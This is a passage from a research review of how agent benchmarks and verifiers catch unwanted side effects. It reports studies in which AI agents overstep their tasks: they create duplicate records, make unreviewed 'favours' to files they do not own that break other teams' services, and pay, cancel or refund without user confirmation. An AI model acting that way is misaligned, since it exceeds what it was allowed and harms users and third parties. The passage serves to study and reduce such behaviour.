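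The two verifiers rejected 252 of the 261 runs with an omission or a wrong value. In the other 9, the omission was harmless because the field already had the right value by default. It seems easier to list what should happen than to rule out everything else. However, Abrich designed his edits after reading the verifiers' code, and he acknowledges that the contrast partly reflects where he looked. His counts also don't measure how often real agents make extra changes without being caught.

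Agents make this kind of mistake without prompting. In AppWorld's published results, 249 runs created a payment request. Of these, 29 made the same call twice, and 6 of those 29 left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed, 9 of them partly because a test required exactly one new request.

The repairs were small. For AppWorld, Abrich added one test to each affected template, which requires the right number of new records. The repaired tests rejected all 6 edited runs and accepted the 6 correct ones. They also accepted 13 older agent runs that the original tests had passed, including one in which the agent had started playing music without being asked. For WorkArena, he kept the evidence outside the web page, and the repaired verifier rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

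Abrich also suggests replacing the tests with a single comparison between the whole end state and the expected one. An extra record would then count as a difference even if nobody had thought to write a test for it. He notes that the same comparison could serve as a penalty in the reward, building on the penalties of Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues. Such a penalty would be very close to an expected-use baseline.

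One cost of this approach is that some tasks have several good outcomes. If a meeting could be at three or at four, a baseline with the meeting at three penalizes an agent that books it for four. A designer could instead list a set $E$ of acceptable end states and measure the distance to the nearest one:

$$d(s_T) = \min_{e \in E} d(s_T;\, e)$$

This works only if the designer can describe the whole set, which is harder than describing one good outcome.

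### From grading to training

A verifier that runs at the end of a task can influence what an agent does during it only if somebody trains the agent on the results. Abrich found three training methods that compute rewards from AppWorld's tests on a set of 90 tasks, 3 of which come from an affected template. In those 3 tasks, an agent that adds an unwanted duplicate gets the same reward as one that does the job correctly, so training would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates. Abrich didn't train any agents, so he could not say whether this matters in practice.

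Even with a complete list, an all-or-nothing reward would be a crude guide in training. One of the three methods gives a reward of 1 only when every test passes, so an agent that has already made one unlisted change loses no further reward by making others. Similarly, a penalty based only on irreversibility treats a broken egg and a burning kitchen alike. Another method rewards the fraction of tests passed, which gives the agent some reason to limit the damage.

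A system can also stop a change before it takes effect. Abrich mentions one called EffectMatch, which compares lasting changes with an approved outcome and blocks those that don't match.

### A penalty for harmful favours

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a penalty that did affect agents' choices during a series of tasks. Two agents share a code repository, and each has its own task and files. One agent, the requester, needs a change to a file that the other owns. The requester is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer has stopped responding. If the owner makes the change without review and outside its own task, this counts as a favour.

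Other teams, which have no agent present, rely on some of the same files. In "trap tasks", the obvious edit breaks one of these teams' services, but a safer edit would serve the requester just as well. A favour counts as harmful if an absent team's tests fail afterwards and undoing the favour makes them pass again. Across four models, 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks were harmful. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused almost no harm, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate reached 75.2% in one version of the experiment.

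For the penalty experiment, Choudhury and colleagues ran one model, GPT-6 Luna, on 200 trap tasks. Normally an agent earned 10 points for each passing test of its own work. With the penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team. The researchers stated this rule in the agents' instructions and reported the losses after each task, but they did not train the model on it.

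Harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1% of all favours, and the share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The table shows the published percentages converted into numbers of tasks. It also includes two conditions in which the agents lost no points but received reports of failed tests. The basic report listed the files responsible, and the detailed report identified the exact edit.

| Condition | Favours in 200 tasks | Harmful | Harmless | Tasks the requester completed |
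|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 155 | 68 | 87 | 155 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 | 141 |
| Basic report | 165 | 42 | 123 | 166 |
| Detailed report | 174 | 36 | 138 | 167 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, and the number of harmless ones rose by 20. Often the owner still helped but chose a safer edit. In one task, the owner raised a page limit for every team when there was no penalty, but created a separate limit for the requester when there was one. The penalty also prevented some useful help. In another task, the owner without the penalty made a harmless change to how long one service kept its logs. With the penalty, it endorsed the change in a message but never made it.

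This penalty applied only to harm, so it can't have made the owner reluctant by penalizing necessary changes. Uncertainty is a more likely cause. The tests agents could run still passed after a harmful edit, so an owner couldn't be sure which edits were safe and could avoid the risk by doing nothing. An expected-use baseline wouldn't remove this reason for inaction when the agent can't tell whether a change is on the list.

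The reports reduced harm about as much as the penalty did, without reducing favours. The comparison isn't clean, because the penalty also came with some feedback and the reports came with an instruction to take them into account. Still, telling agents which edit caused the damage seems to have been at least as useful as penalising them for it.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried something close to a strict list of expected changes. On a different set of tasks, they told agents not to make any change that their own task didn't need. The share of tasks in which agents did favours fell from 86% to zero, and so did the share of tasks that requesters completed. In a smaller test, with the reviewer available throughout, agents did no favours and requesters completed 93% of their tasks. A strict list may therefore work if someone is available to approve exceptions.

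### Labelling tools instead of tasks

Writing a separate list for every task takes time, so *Small agents should know what their tools do* derives many of the checks from the tools instead. Each tool in its simulated office has a label showing whether it only reads data, makes a change the user can correct later, or does something irreversible. The label also shows which records the tool affects and whether calling it twice has the same result as calling it once. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients have read it, even though the only change to the mailbox is an added message.

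A verifier replays the agent's calls and fails the run if a record outside the task's goal has changed. It also fails the run if the agent did something irreversible without the user's confirmation, repeated an action that creates a duplicate, or changed a record without reading it first. These rules apply to any task that uses the tools, but each task needs its own goal.

The researchers then trained small language models on correct runs. Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters changed unrelated records in 10% of the ordinary office tasks. Training raised its success rate from 53% to 99% on the kinds of task included in the training, and from 52% to 81% on a harder set that also included new kinds. On an online shop whose tools were not part of the training, its success rate rose from 74% to 83%.

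However, the trained model became less careful in the shop, where it paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 24 times in 547 tasks, compared with 7 before training. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools, not before irreversible actions in general. Adding the labels to the tools' descriptions and renaming some tools during training reduced the number only to 19, a change the researchers did not consider significant. A variant that also trained on pairs of good and bad actions made only 5 unconfirmed calls, but its success rate was 16.6 percentage points lower than that of a comparison model trained only on good actions.

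### Counting records and measuring fuel

These lists mostly describe kinds of change. Any amounts they give are for things the task should produce, such as items ordered or payment requests sent. An exact number makes sense there because producing too few is as wrong as producing too many. But with an exact number for fuel, a van that used less than expected would also fail, which is the same problem absolute differences had in the van example.

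The agent's own resource use usually doesn't change the database. Pysklo and colleagues report how many tokens each model used and what it cost, but these figures don't affect whether the agent passes a task. An agent could use twice as many tokens as necessary and still match the expected state.

The tool-labelling study comes closer to an allowance for resource use. Its program generates an efficient plan for each task and records how many calls the agent makes beyond that plan. In the ordinary office tasks, efficient plans used an average of 2.11 calls and deliberately wasteful ones used 4.52. The agent doesn't fail a task for making extra calls, but the model learned to make fewer of them by training on efficient runs. Unlike asking for confirmation, this habit carried over to new tools. In the unfamiliar shop, the model made 0.63 unnecessary calls per task instead of 0.86, and its output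 fell from 336 tokens per task to 121.

The efficient plan is a stricter standard than normal careful use, because it allows no calls for checking or recovering from a mistake. The researchers could produce it because they had built the whole simulated world and knew what every call would do. Making such a plan for the van would require predicting the traffic and the wind.
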